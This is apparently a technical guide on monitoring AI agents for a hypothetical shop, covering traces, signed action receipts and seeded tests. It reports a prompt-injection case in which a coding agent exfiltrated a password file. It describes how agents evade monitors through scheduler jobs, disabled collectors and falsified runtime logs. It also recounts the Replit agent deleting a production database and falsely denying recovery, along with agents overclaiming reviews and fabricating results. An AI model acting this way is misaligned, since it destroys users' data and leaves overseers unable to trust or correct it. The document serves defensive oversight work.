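The shop's traces are thinnest for code runs. A script may contact ten servers, but the agent's trace contains one `execute_tool` span. AgentSight, a research tool from 2025, records such activity without any cooperation from the agent's code. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built it on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. It works in four steps:

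1. It reads the agent's traffic with the model inside the encryption library, just before encryption or just after decryption.
2. It records system events such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a network address, and keeps only those from the agent's process and the processes descended from it.
3. It links an event to a model response if the event follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if a file name, address or command in the response reappears in the event.
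4. It gives the combined record to a second language model, which looks for suspicious behaviour.

The paper reports three case studies. In the first, a coding agent followed a link in a project's instructions to a page with a hidden prompt, then read the machine's password file and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole chain in 521 events and merged them into 37, and its second model rated the run a likely attack. In the other two, AgentSight caught an agent repeating the same failed web search and showed six coding agents delaying one another by locking shared files.

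AgentSight added little to the running time of three programming tasks. The increases were 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, an average of 2.9%, with three runs per task. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on a newer version of the same coding agent and found increases of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. The two results support each other, though both come from short coding tasks on a single machine. Neither paper measures how many actions AgentSight misses or how often it links an event to the wrong response.

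Bao and colleagues identify one kind of action that AgentSight misses. Suppose an agent adds an hourly job to the system's scheduler and exits. An hour later, the scheduler runs the job, which opens a connection to an attacker. AgentSight cannot connect the attack to the model's response because the scheduler isn't descended from the agent's process and an hour is far outside the half-second window. AgentLoupe makes the connection by labeling each file the agent writes and passing the label to any process that later opens or runs that file. This worked in both of the paper's case studies and increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0%. The paper has not yet measured how often the labels spread too far or get lost.

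The shop's traces do not show which of the 1,000 monthly code runs contacted the role service, but even the simpler tool would. It would have to run on the machine that hosts the sandbox, and it could not observe work on the model provider's servers. Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries they monitor "tamper-proof", which is too strong, because a script that gained administrator rights on the host machine could switch the collector off.

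### Which signals help to locate a fault

Two studies from August 2026 tested whether someone with a trace can find what went wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, took five multi-agent applications, including a database assistant and a recruitment assistant, and deliberately broke them in ten ways. They ran each application on five inputs, once with each fault and once with none, producing 275 traces. They then removed all signs of the injected fault and asked five language models to identify it.

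The best of them, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, when guessing would achieve about 9%. It picked the right component in 31% and got both right in 22%. The averages hide large differences between faults. This table shows how often the right answer was among the model's top three, for a selection of them:

| Fault | Found, out of 25 |
|---|---:|
| Tool returns an error | 24 |
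| Request to another agent times out | 23 |
| Tool is 15 seconds slow | 11 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | 10 |
| Tool's output is corrupted | 4 |
| Guardrail passes a forbidden request | 1 |

The models found faults that leave an explicit error but mostly missed those that leave a normal-looking trace. Giving them a fault-free trace of the same input for comparison helped with some of these. For one mid-sized model, it raised detection of oversized context by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It did not help with the bypassed guardrail, because the guardrail result is also "pass" in the fault-free trace.

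AI diagnosis could improve on these scores, since the study used general-purpose models without examples or special training, and models stronger than DeepSeek-v4-pro now exist. But even a better model would need to know what the guardrail should have decided. The shop can supply this by recording the amount, the cap in force and the verdict together. If a script raised the cap to $1,000, a $900 refund would appear as "pass" in a bare log, but as "900, cap 1,000, pass" in the fuller one. A one-line check comparing the logged cap with the official $200 would then catch the change without a language model.

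*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) varies the telemetry instead of the fault. In each of its 216 faulty traces, an early step selects the wrong record, every later step handles that record correctly, and a final check reports the mismatch. A shop agent would make this kind of error if it picked the wrong one of a customer's two orders and then refunded it correctly. Five models tried to find the step where the error began.

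In Zhu and Pu's tests, models given all the telemetry found the origin of a failure in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. With only the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's generic ones, they still detected nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. When Zhu and Pu removed only the reference that each step had selected, accuracy fell to zero for every model.

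Some of this follows from the design. The traces come in pairs that become identical once that reference is removed, so no method could tell their origins apart. The near-perfect detection depends on the final check, and the shop has no such check for role grants. The OpenTelemetry-style view is also deliberately sparse, and a team that opted in to recording arguments would have more data. Still, the result shows that the first fields to add are the order number, account or role that each step selected, and the source of that value.

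### Internal telemetry and the weakness of reasoning text

To reconstruct why the agent chose a refund, the shop needs to know what the model had in front of it and what the surrounding software decided. Most of this takes little space:

| Item | What it helps to establish | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answered | Whether the vendor changed the model between two runs | Exact version name |
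| Instructions and tool definitions | What the model could request | Version number |
| Retrieved passages | Which refund policy the model read | Document identifier and version |
| Guardrail decision | Whether the check ran, and against what limit | Value, limit, verdict |
| Memory | Which earlier run supplied a remembered line | Identifier of the run that wrote it |

The version in the third row is easy to overlook. Under OpenTelemetry, each retrieved document should have at least an identifier and a relevance score. If the shop edits its refund policy without changing the identifier, the trace cannot show which text the model received.

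The memory entry matters because the cause of an action may lie in an earlier run. In their second case study, Bao and colleagues had one session write an instruction into a file that the agent reads at start-up. A later, separate session received an ordinary request and silently ran a command because of that instruction. The later session's trace would show the request and the command, but not how one led to the other.

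Reasoning text, which some models write before they act, is weak evidence of what was done because it is written before the action takes place. If a model reasons that it will refund $60, the text is the same whether a guardrail then blocks the refund, the call times out or a retry pays twice. The text is better evidence of why the model acted, but a model can leave out something that influenced it or give a reason it did not use. Some vendors also show only a summary of the text.

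The reasoning text is still useful for finding discrepancies. If the reasoning before a role grant mentions a manager's approval and the approval system has no record of one, the shop has something to investigate. Missing reasoning text is a much smaller gap than a missing record of the grant, and the shop could ship without the text.

### How much content to keep

Recording everything would fill most of these gaps, but it would copy customers' private details into a system that many engineers can search. Full traces are also large. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the median trace was about 108,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the largest was about 638,000.

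OpenTelemetry describes three options for handling instructions, inputs and outputs. The default is not to record them. A team can instead put them on the spans, which suits testing before release, or keep them in a separate store and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for production systems with sensitive or bulky data, because it can have its own access rules. A separate store also lets the shop delete a customer's conversation without losing the record of the refund. The conventions don't yet specify how to write the reference, so each team has to choose a format and check that its links work.

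Sampling does not necessarily limit what the separate store holds, because libraries that support such a store should pass on the content of every model call, whether or not the sampler keeps the trace. A team that samples 10% of its traces could therefore hold the text of every conversation while discarding the tool spans for 90% of them, nearly the opposite of what an auditor wants. Tools like AgentSight need similar care because they read decrypted messages before any redaction in the agent's own telemetry can apply.

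A trace can store a hash of a text instead of the text itself. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, which can confirm that a copy is identical but cannot be directly turned back into the original. Hashes work well for instructions, policies and tool definitions, because the company keeps the originals and can compare them. They work badly for customer data, because some values are easy to guess. A refund of up to $200 has only 20,000 possible values in whole cents, so anyone with the hash can try them all in well under a second. Email addresses are almost as easy to recover with a list of customers. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops anyone without the key from guessing this way. But if the shop has deleted the original message, an investigator cannot use a hash to find out what the customer asked for.

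Redaction is more useful if the team does it field by field. Blanking every argument of the refund tool would remove the order number, which is the kind of selected reference that Zhu and Pu's models needed. Keeping more text does not always help, though. In the other study, DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 21.6% on the raw traces and 24.8% on a compact version with one line per span, and the raw version cost 8.6 times as much to process.

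The shop could divide its records like this:

| Path | Fields in the trace | Text in the separate store |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Order number, status | None |
| Ticket note | Ticket number, note identifier | None, as the ticket system holds the note |
| Refund | Order number, amount, cap in force, verdict, confirmation number | Conversation, until the period for disputes ends |
| Code run | Network addresses contacted, files written, exit status | Script |
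| Role grant | Role, recipient, approval, policy version, credential | The request that led to the grant |

When an agent runs code, saving the script is not enough to show what the code did, because the script may download a package whose code the operator never sees. The sandbox's host, rather than the script or the agent, has to record network addresses and file writes.

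## Receipts: evidence that an action took place

An agent can give a false account of its actions, such as running code, issuing a refund or granting a role. Staff can check that account against a receipt, but how much the receipt proves depends on who signs it.

### The Replit deletion and other false reports

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted a production database that held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's account.

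The agent's messages then stated that it had destroyed all versions of the data and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database. Both statements were false. The rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in a 19 July post reproduced in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

Most of the public detail comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Masad also said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, so the false statement may have come from missing information. Lemkin could still have lost his data if he had relied on that statement.

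A signed record from the database could have shown which command deleted the data and when, but not whether the data could be recovered, because that depended on which backups still existed. To find out, Lemkin needed to check the database service's list of backups or try the rollback.

False reports also occur in ordinary work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models long but feasible review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file it was supposed to review, even though seeing one distinctive line counted as looking at a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final report claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as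 agents that looked at every file. These rates are for file reviews by models that now have newer versions, so they don't predict how often the shop's agent would misreport a refund.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Teams can fix one cause of this, because agents that received an explicit failure message reported the failure honestly. If the payment call times out, the shop's runtime should therefore give the model a clear "outcome unknown" status instead of an empty result. This should make false statements rarer, but staff still need evidence to catch the rest.

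### What each signer can prove

A signer normally creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The draft standard *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) says that a valid receipt proves only that someone issued the record with a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that "the world changed the way the record suggests", because the signer could have recorded something false.

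Three parties could sign a receipt for the shop's $60 kettle refund:

| Signer | What a valid receipt proves | Who could forge or withhold it | Cost to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's runtime | The runtime recorded this call and this result | Anyone who controls the runtime or steals its key | A change to the shop's own code |
| A gateway run by the shop | The request reached the gateway, which allowed or refused it | Anyone who controls the gateway or steals its key | A new component that every call must pass through |
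| The payment service | The service received the request and reported this outcome | The payment service, or anyone who steals its key | The service's vendor has to build the feature |

A runtime receipt is enough to catch a model that reports a refund that never happened, because the model never holds the key. It gives little protection against an attacker who takes over the runtime, or against an employee who wants to hide a mistake and can change the runtime's code.

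A gateway moves the key to a separate program. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a receipt format that records the decision maker, the tool, the result of the policy check and the time. Such a receipt is evidence only of the decision, so it could show that the gateway allowed the kettle refund even if the payment service then declined it. A gateway also produces no receipt for calls that bypass it. The shop's sandbox can contact the role service directly, so a gateway in front of the agent's declared tools would miss those calls unless the shop blocked that route.

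The payment service has the best evidence of what happened to the payment, and the shop cannot forge its signature. But if the service signs when it accepts a refund into a queue, its receipt doesn't show that the customer received the money.

It also matters who signs the record of an approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which an agent emails a document after someone confirms the action in its chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the server that issues permissions has none covering that email. The log therefore shows only that the agent's interface recorded a click under someone's account. For a role grant, the shop needs one record from the approval system and another from the role service, because proof of the grant doesn't show that a manager approved it.

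### Receipts from the agent's runtime

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a runtime that issues a receipt for every tool call, which is meant to catch false statements quickly enough for a live conversation. Cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly can take minutes per query, and they don't catch a model that runs correctly but makes something up.

Applied to the kettle refund, the receipt would contain these fields:

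| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | A unique identifier | The value the model cites when it mentions the refund |
| `tool_name` | The tool that ran | `issue_refund` |
| `input_hash` | A hash of the tool's inputs | Hash of the order number and amount |
| `output_hash` | A hash of the raw output | Hash of the payment service's response |
| `result_count` | The number of results | 1 |
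| `facts` | Values that the runtime extracts from the output | $60 and the confirmation number |
| `timestamp_ms` | The time of the call | Date and time in milliseconds |
| `duration_ms` | How long the call took | 150 |
| `signature` | A code calculated from other fields and a secret key | A value that the runtime can recalculate |

The signature is an HMAC, a code created and checked with the same secret key, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one. An HMAC is acceptable for the shop's internal checks, but the receipt would not convince a bank or a customer who distrusts the shop.

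The formula in the paper also leaves a gap because it covers the identifier, tool name, two hashes and timestamp, but not `result_count` or `facts`. Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature, but under the printed formula it would not. Somebody with access to the stored receipts could also change $60 to $160 in `facts` and the signature would still verify. The shop could detect the change by comparing the receipt with the payment service's original response, if it had kept that response. A team that adopts the design should sign every field.

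After each call, the runtime passes the tool's output and the receipt's identifier to the model. The model labels each claim in its reply, for example as a tool result or an inference, and cites the receipt that supports it. A separate program checks the claims against the receipts. If the reply mentions a refund of $80 and the receipt shows $60, the program flags a mismatch. If the cited receipt does not exist, it flags an invented tool call.

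Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained an error that he had injected, with 200 examples of each type:

| Injected error | Detected |
|---|---:|
| The response refers to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| The response claims that a search found nothing when it found something | 91.3% |
| The response changes a fact in the tool's output | 89.1% |
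| The response changes the number of results | 87.6% |
| The response presents an inference as a tool result | 82.3% |
| The response cites a source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, false alarms on 4% of the correct responses, and 12 milliseconds of added time per response. The six groups are the same size, so the average of their detection rates should also be 91%, but it is 87%.

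A bigger limitation is that the errors were artificial. Changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" in a correct response creates the kind of mismatch that a receipt can expose. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler, and a misleading paraphrase can agree with every field in the receipt. The false alarms also matter at the shop's volume, where 3,000 correct refund messages a month would produce 120 of them if the 4% rate carried over.

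The benchmark assumes that the runtime records every call truthfully. It tests whether the model's reply matches the receipts, so it provides no evidence about runtimes that fail to issue them.

### Receipts from the receiving service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service on the other end of a call should issue the receipt. His protocol, Sello, is for people whose agents may run on someone else's computers, so it assumes that both the agent and the company running it could be dishonest. For the kettle refund, it would work like this:

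1. **Token.** The shop's agent presents an authorisation token, a signed credential that also contains the shop's public encryption key. An attacker who replaced the key would invalidate the token's signature.
2. **Encryption.** The payment service checks the token and makes or refuses the refund. It writes a short record with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and response. It then encrypts the record so that only the shop can read it.
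3. **Service signature.** The payment service signs the encrypted record with its own private key, which neither the agent nor the shop holds.
4. **Public log.** The service sends the signed record to a public log that only allows additions. Independent witnesses also sign the state of the log, which makes it hard for the log's operator to rewrite entries secretly. The log returns a proof that it contains the receipt.
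5. **Retrieval.** The shop calculates a hash of the token and asks the log for all receipts filed under it. For each one, it checks the log's proof, finds the payment service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the record.

The standard record contains hashes instead of the order number and amount, although a service may add its own fields. If the payment service does not add the amount, the shop can confirm the $60 only by hashing its own copy of the request. If it has lost the request, it would know that a refund happened but not the amount.

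Figuera measured the overhead of receipts on a laptop. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. Each signed record was 467 bytes. Creating receipts for the shop's 3,000 monthly refunds would take about 1.4 seconds of processor time and 1.4 megabytes of storage. The test used a simulated log on the same machine, so it leaves out the delay of sending receipts to a real log. A service could send them in the background after answering the agent.

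The larger difficulty is persuading services to take part. Figuera says that no service has adopted these receipts and that services currently have no reason to issue them. He suggests that regulation might require them, payment networks might make settlement depend on them, or customers might pay more for services that provide them. Existing European law doesn't require them. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging but, as Zhao points out, doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who must write them.

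Figuera also describes two ways in which Sello can fail to reveal an action:

- **Suppressed receipts.** If the agent acts without calling a participating service, nobody issues a receipt. For example, a script that raises the shop's refund cap in a local file would leave no trace in the public log. The owner cannot distinguish an inactive agent from one that acts elsewhere.
- **Colluding services.** A service can sign a false record in cooperation with the company running the agent. Receipts from other services involved in the same task might expose the contradiction, but the protocol does not guarantee this.

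Sello's rule for removing duplicates could also hide a double refund caused by a retry. The rule treats receipts from the same second as one event if their service key, token, action, input and output all match. Two real $60 refunds would usually have different confirmation numbers and therefore different output hashes. But if the service returned only "success" for both within the same second, the shop would count one refund instead of two.

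Figuera compares Sello with seven related systems and marks all seven as lacking signatures from the receiving service. This seems too strict for Signet, which he also describes as letting an MCP server sign responses with its own key. Still, the shop can't base its release plan on receipts that its payment service doesn't offer.

### A genuine record can be incomplete

Checking a signature establishes that a record is genuine, but neither that check nor a hash chain establishes that no records are missing.

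The following chain uses simple arithmetic in place of a real hash function. Each entry stores the previous entry's fingerprint. Multiplying that number by 7, adding the refund amount and keeping the last three digits gives the entry's own fingerprint.

| Entry | Refund | Stored fingerprint of previous entry | Own fingerprint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | $45 | 60 | 465 |
| 3 | $120 | 465 | 375 |

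If somebody changes the second refund to $145, its fingerprint becomes 7 × 60 + 145 = 565, but the third entry still stores 465, so the check fails. A real chain uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which makes it impractical to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

Now suppose the agent also made a $200 refund between the second and third entries but never logged it. The chain still contains 60, 465 and 375, as it would if the refund had never happened. The check succeeds because every entry in the log is unchanged.

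The last entry in the chain is also vulnerable. If somebody changes the third refund to $20, no later entry stores the old fingerprint to reveal the change. Deleting that refund would also leave a valid chain of two. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last event.

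Someone outside the team can protect the end of the chain by keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint and entry count, as *BioFirewall* (2026) recommends for its own log. That copy would also expose an administrator who rewrote the entire chain. It would not reveal the missing $200 refund, because the fingerprint would be 375 and the entry count would be three in either case.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder is not meant to be complete and does not capture actions that bypass it. The full system took only about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for ordinary logging. Publishing a fingerprint for every 100 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost a projected $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about $1.20 for all the shop's monthly actions. For internal audits, though, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in storage that prevents overwriting sufficient.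 A public blockchain is useful mainly when organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral record keeper.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified a coding agent's runtime to write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The runtime's own hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger of the traffic between the runtime and the model exposed all 28 falsehoods.

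The paper also reports gaps in the records that nobody had introduced deliberately. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 runs. For instance, when a model requested several calls at once, the runtime rejected the whole reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. These calls never ran, so the omission did not hide a side effect, but an investigator would not know that the model had attempted them.

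Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second one. In another test by Dai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed 49% of altered records, and panels of three people noticed 37%. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime.

Zhao proves that stronger signatures cannot solve this problem. In one example month, an agent makes and logs 20 approved role grants. In another, it makes and logs the same 20 but also makes one that nobody approved and that it does not log. The two signed logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same answer for both months. Answering that every grant had approval would be wrong for the second month, and answering that one did not would be wrong for the first. To avoid both errors, the rule must report that the log is not enough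 to decide.

Disproving a claim that every grant had approval takes less evidence than proving it. One confirmed grant with no matching approval in a complete approval record is enough to disprove the claim, while proving it requires evidence that would have revealed any unapproved grant.

Figuera notes that the operator of a public log could also return only 10 receipts when 20 exist, and all 10 would pass every check. The owner could download the whole log, query several independent logs, or require the operator to sign a statement that the results are complete. These measures help find every receipt that a service published, but they cannot recover one that it never issued.

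### Using the receiving system's audit log

The shop can check for unrecorded actions without waiting for services to adopt a receipt protocol. Its payment service already keeps a ledger, and many business systems keep an audit log of changes. These records are usually unsigned, but they can include actions that the agent's traces omit.

The runtime creates a run identifier and sends it with the refund request. The payment service stores the identifier in a reference field beside the amount and confirmation number, which lets staff match the ledger against the traces. If a script contacts the payment service directly and omits the identifier, the refund still appears in the ledger, but its reference field is empty, so staff know to investigate.

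Zhao's email example shows why the agent also needs its own account. The agent's signed log contains three emails, but the mail gateway records four from the same account. Either the agent or a person who shares the account may have sent the fourth. A credential that only the agent could use would remove that ambiguity.

The shop could use these records:

| Path | Independent record | What to check before relying on it |
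|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Database access log | Whether the database logs reads as well as changes |
| Ticket note | Ticket history | Whether the agent's account can delete history |
| Refund | Payment ledger | Whether it stores the run identifier and every retry |
| Code run | Network and file log from the sandbox's host | Whether a script can switch the log off |
| Role grant | Role service's audit log | Whether it identifies the agent, the recipient and the role |

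Code runs are the one case where the shop can't always use the receiver's record, because a script can contact a website whose logs the shop will never see. The nearest substitute is the host's log, which can show that the script made a connection but is weaker evidence of what the website received.

The model's vendor may also hold a useful record. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside ledger exactly. Such copies can confirm what the model received and returned, but not that a requested refund took place or that the runtime gave the model a truthful tool result. In 11 runs, the researchers made the runtime report a failed software test as a success, and the false result reached the model as well. Only a record of the test program's exit status exposed it.

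A signed receipt is more portable than an ordinary audit log, so a signature is most useful when the record has to leave the system that created it. If an employee exports the payment ledger to a spreadsheet, for example, somebody can edit the spreadsheet. A person investigating a dispute should therefore get the entries directly from the payment service.

Wrongly granting someone a role can let them edit or delete the role service's audit log, including the entry for that grant. The role service should therefore send each entry immediately to storage that none of its own roles can change.

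## Measure the gap before release

The shop can compare its agent's traces with the logs of the systems that receive the actions, but before release it has few live actions to compare, so staff can run a seeded test. They perform actions whose number and content they already know, then look for each one in both records.

### Seeding known actions on every path

Researchers at the monitoring company Datadog ran a test of this kind on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. They created an agent, made changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, and searched the audit log (Datadog Security Labs, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). After 24 hours, the log still had no entries for changes to the agent's authentication, sharing, conversation logging or published version. Someone with editing rights could have opened the agent to anonymous users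 and turned off its conversation logging without leaving a record. Microsoft reproduced the problem within two weeks of the report.

The shop can test its own agent in six steps:

1. List the actions to perform on every path in the inventory, and keep the list where the agent cannot read or change it. Each action should contain a value that appears nowhere else, such as a refund of exactly $41.37, so that staff can find its records even if the run identifier gets lost.
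2. Perform the actions with the configuration that will go live, including its credentials, guardrails and sampling rules. A test that keeps every trace says little about a live system that keeps 10%.
3. Confirm that each action took place, for example by checking the balance on the test customer's card. A model may decline a request or choose another tool, and an action that never happened can't be missing from a log.
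4. Wait for the slowest log. Datadog's researchers found only two kinds of Copilot Studio event after 30 minutes, so they waited a full day before counting anything as missing.
5. Export the agent's record and the receiving system's record, and match them by run identifier.
6. For each path, count the actions whose trace entry contains every field the shop has decided to keep.

Staff should test the riskier paths on harmless targets. They can grant roles to dummy accounts and run a sandbox script that contacts a known server and writes a known file. To test images, they can have the agent reply with a picture hosted on the shop's own server, whose access log will show the request. Most of the refunds can go through the payment service's test mode, but staff should also make a few real refunds to the company's own cards because the test ledger may be separate from the real one.

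The requests can come from a live model or from a recording. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, recorded 96 model responses and replayed them, so that every version of an agent runtime received the same requests. Replay needs no new model calls and makes a failed test easy to repeat. But it cannot show whether a differently worded conversation leaves a different record, so some of the seeded actions should come from the live model, with varied requests.

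### Matching the two records

Each seeded action that took place can end up in one of several positions:

| Agent's trace | Receiving system's record | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The action is on record, and staff should check that the details agree |
| Missing | Present | The trace has a gap |
| Present | Missing | The receiving system's log has a gap |
| Missing | Missing | Both records have a gap |
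| One entry | Two entries | A retry may have repeated the action |

In live traffic, an entry that appears only in the trace is harder to interpret, because the request may have failed before it reached the receiving system.

If the systems do not share an identifier, staff have to match entries by user and approximate time, which sometimes pairs the wrong entries. *The Audit Trail Mismatch*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, gives a hypothetical example.

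The unique values in a seeded test can hide this problem. Staff could match the $41.37 refund by its amount even if the run identifier never reached the payment service, but this would not work for live refunds, many of which share an amount. The shop should therefore count a refund it can match only by amount as an identifier failure, and report it separately from a missing entry.

Sometimes the record exists but the tester cannot see it. In *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, Bertram (2026) starts with one harmless test prompt, then checks whether auditing is on, whether a policy keeps the text and whether the investigator has permission to read it. Whoever searches for the shop's seeded actions should use an account with full read access, or the test will show gaps that do not exist.

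Coverage is the share of seeded actions on a path that have a complete trace entry. The shop should report it separately for each path, because average coverage would still be 99.96% if the traces missed all 20 monthly role grants.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the shop seeds 300 refunds and finds all of them in the traces. Some live refunds could still go unrecorded, because a rare fault may not have occurred during the test. Let p be the true share of refunds that the traces miss. If each refund has the same independent chance of being missed, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

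(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300, p is 0.0099, or about 1%. The shop makes 3,000 refunds a month, so up to about 30 of them could be missing from the traces. This is an upper limit, and the same result is consistent with none missing.

For a small p, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use the same calculation when nobody in a small trial has a particular side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it the same way. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials. To show that the traces miss less than 0.1% of refunds, the shop needs about 3,000 clean trials, which is as many refunds as the agent makes in a month.

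The same 1% bound means something different on each path:

| Path | Actions a month | Most that could be missing after 300 clean trials |
|---|---:|---:|
| Order lookup | 40,000 | 400 |
| Ticket note | 8,000 | 80 |
| Refund | 3,000 | 30 |
| Code run | 1,000 | 10 |
| Role grant | 20 | 0.2 |

For role grants, the bound is one missing grant every five months. Seeding makes this bound possible because 300 grants would take 15 months to accumulate in ordinary use. If the shop seeded only 20 grants and found them all, the bound would be 14%, or nearly three missing grants a month.

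If one of the 300 refunds is missing, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or 47 a month. The team should then find the cause, repair it and run all 300 again, because the earlier trials tested different software. Repeating the test without a repair will eventually produce a clean result by luck.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble live use. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but the 96 captured responses contained only 42 distinct requests. He warns against treating the results as evidence from hundreds of independent cases. Similarly, repeating one $60 refund 300 times would mostly test a single path through the code. The shop should vary the amount, payment method and wording of the request, and run some refunds simultaneously.

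A clean result is also not evidence of complete telemetry if the test could not have found a gap. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before trusting a report of zero harmful events. The shop can check its matching program by deleting five entries from a copy of the exported traces. If the program doesn't report all five as missing, its earlier result of zero can't be trusted.

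### Estimating what both records missed

Staff know how many actions took place in a seeded test. For a pilot, in which real customers use the agent for a short time, they can only estimate the number from two incomplete records. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing the animals from one catch and then counting how many marked ones appear in a second.

Suppose a pilot's traces contain 900 completed writes, the receiving systems' records contain 950, and 870 appear in both:

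| | In the receiving systems' records | Not in them |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the traces | 870 | 30 |
| Not in the traces | 80 | Unknown |

The traces caught 870 of the 950 writes that the receiving systems recorded, or 91.6%. If they caught the same share of all writes, the 900 they contain are 91.6% of the total:

total ≈ 900 × 950 / 870 ≈ 983

The two records together contain 870 + 30 + 80 = 980 different writes, so both probably missed about three.

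This estimate depends on the two records failing independently, so that a write missing from the traces is no more likely than any other to be missing from the receiving systems' records. A fault that affects both records breaks that assumption. If a network failure had erased another 100 writes from both, the three counts and the estimate of 983 would be unchanged, but the true total would be about 1,083.

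A single fault can leave gaps in two records at once. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that from 2 September 2024, a bug in one of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents left incomplete logs for several services, including sign-in records and security alerts. A customer comparing two of those logs could have missed the gap because both lacked entries from the same period. Before relying on the estimate, the shop should check whether its two records share a server, a network connection or a collection program.

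Failed matches distort the result in the other direction. If 40 of the 870 pairs lose their run identifiers, only 830 match, and the estimate rises to 1,030. Staff would then count 1,020 apparently different writes and conclude that another ten were missing from both records. The two records must also count the same thing, so staff should remove failed attempts from the traces before they start.

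The pilot is most useful for finding paths that nobody put in the inventory. Staff can investigate the 80 writes that appear only in the receiving systems' records. If many came from the code sandbox, for example, the shop has found a route that its seeded tests missed.

### Testing timeouts and other faults

The 300 refunds all ran under normal conditions, so the 1% bound applies only to refunds like them. The shop should also cause these faults deliberately:

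| Fault | How to cause it | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Let the payment service make the refund but hold back its reply | "Outcome unknown", followed by the actual outcome |
| Retry | Drop the first reply and let the software try again | Every attempt, with one identifier for the refund |
| Cancelled run | Close the chat just after the refund request leaves | The cancellation and the outcome of the refund |
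| Sub-agent | Have a second agent carry out the action | The run identifier of the original request |
| Stopped collector | Switch off the program that gathers the spans | An alert, and the start and end of the gap |

The shop forces 20 timeouts. Each time, the refund's span ends with a timeout error and the trace never receives an outcome, although the payment ledger shows what happened to the money. Pooling these trials with the ordinary ones would give 300 successes out of 320, or 94%, which is the success rate of neither normal refunds nor timeouts. The same formula gives a lower bound of 86% on the true failure rate for timeouts, because at any lower rate, 20 failures out of 20 would have had less than a 5% chance.

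How much this matters depends on how often live refunds time out. If one in 200 did, the shop would have 15 refunds a month, worth about $900, with no outcome in the traces.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) identifies three options for a runtime that does not know an action's outcome: send the request again, treat it as complete or try to reverse it. Any of them can be wrong for a refund. Sending the request again may pay the customer twice, treating it as complete may leave the customer unpaid, and there may be no payment to reverse.

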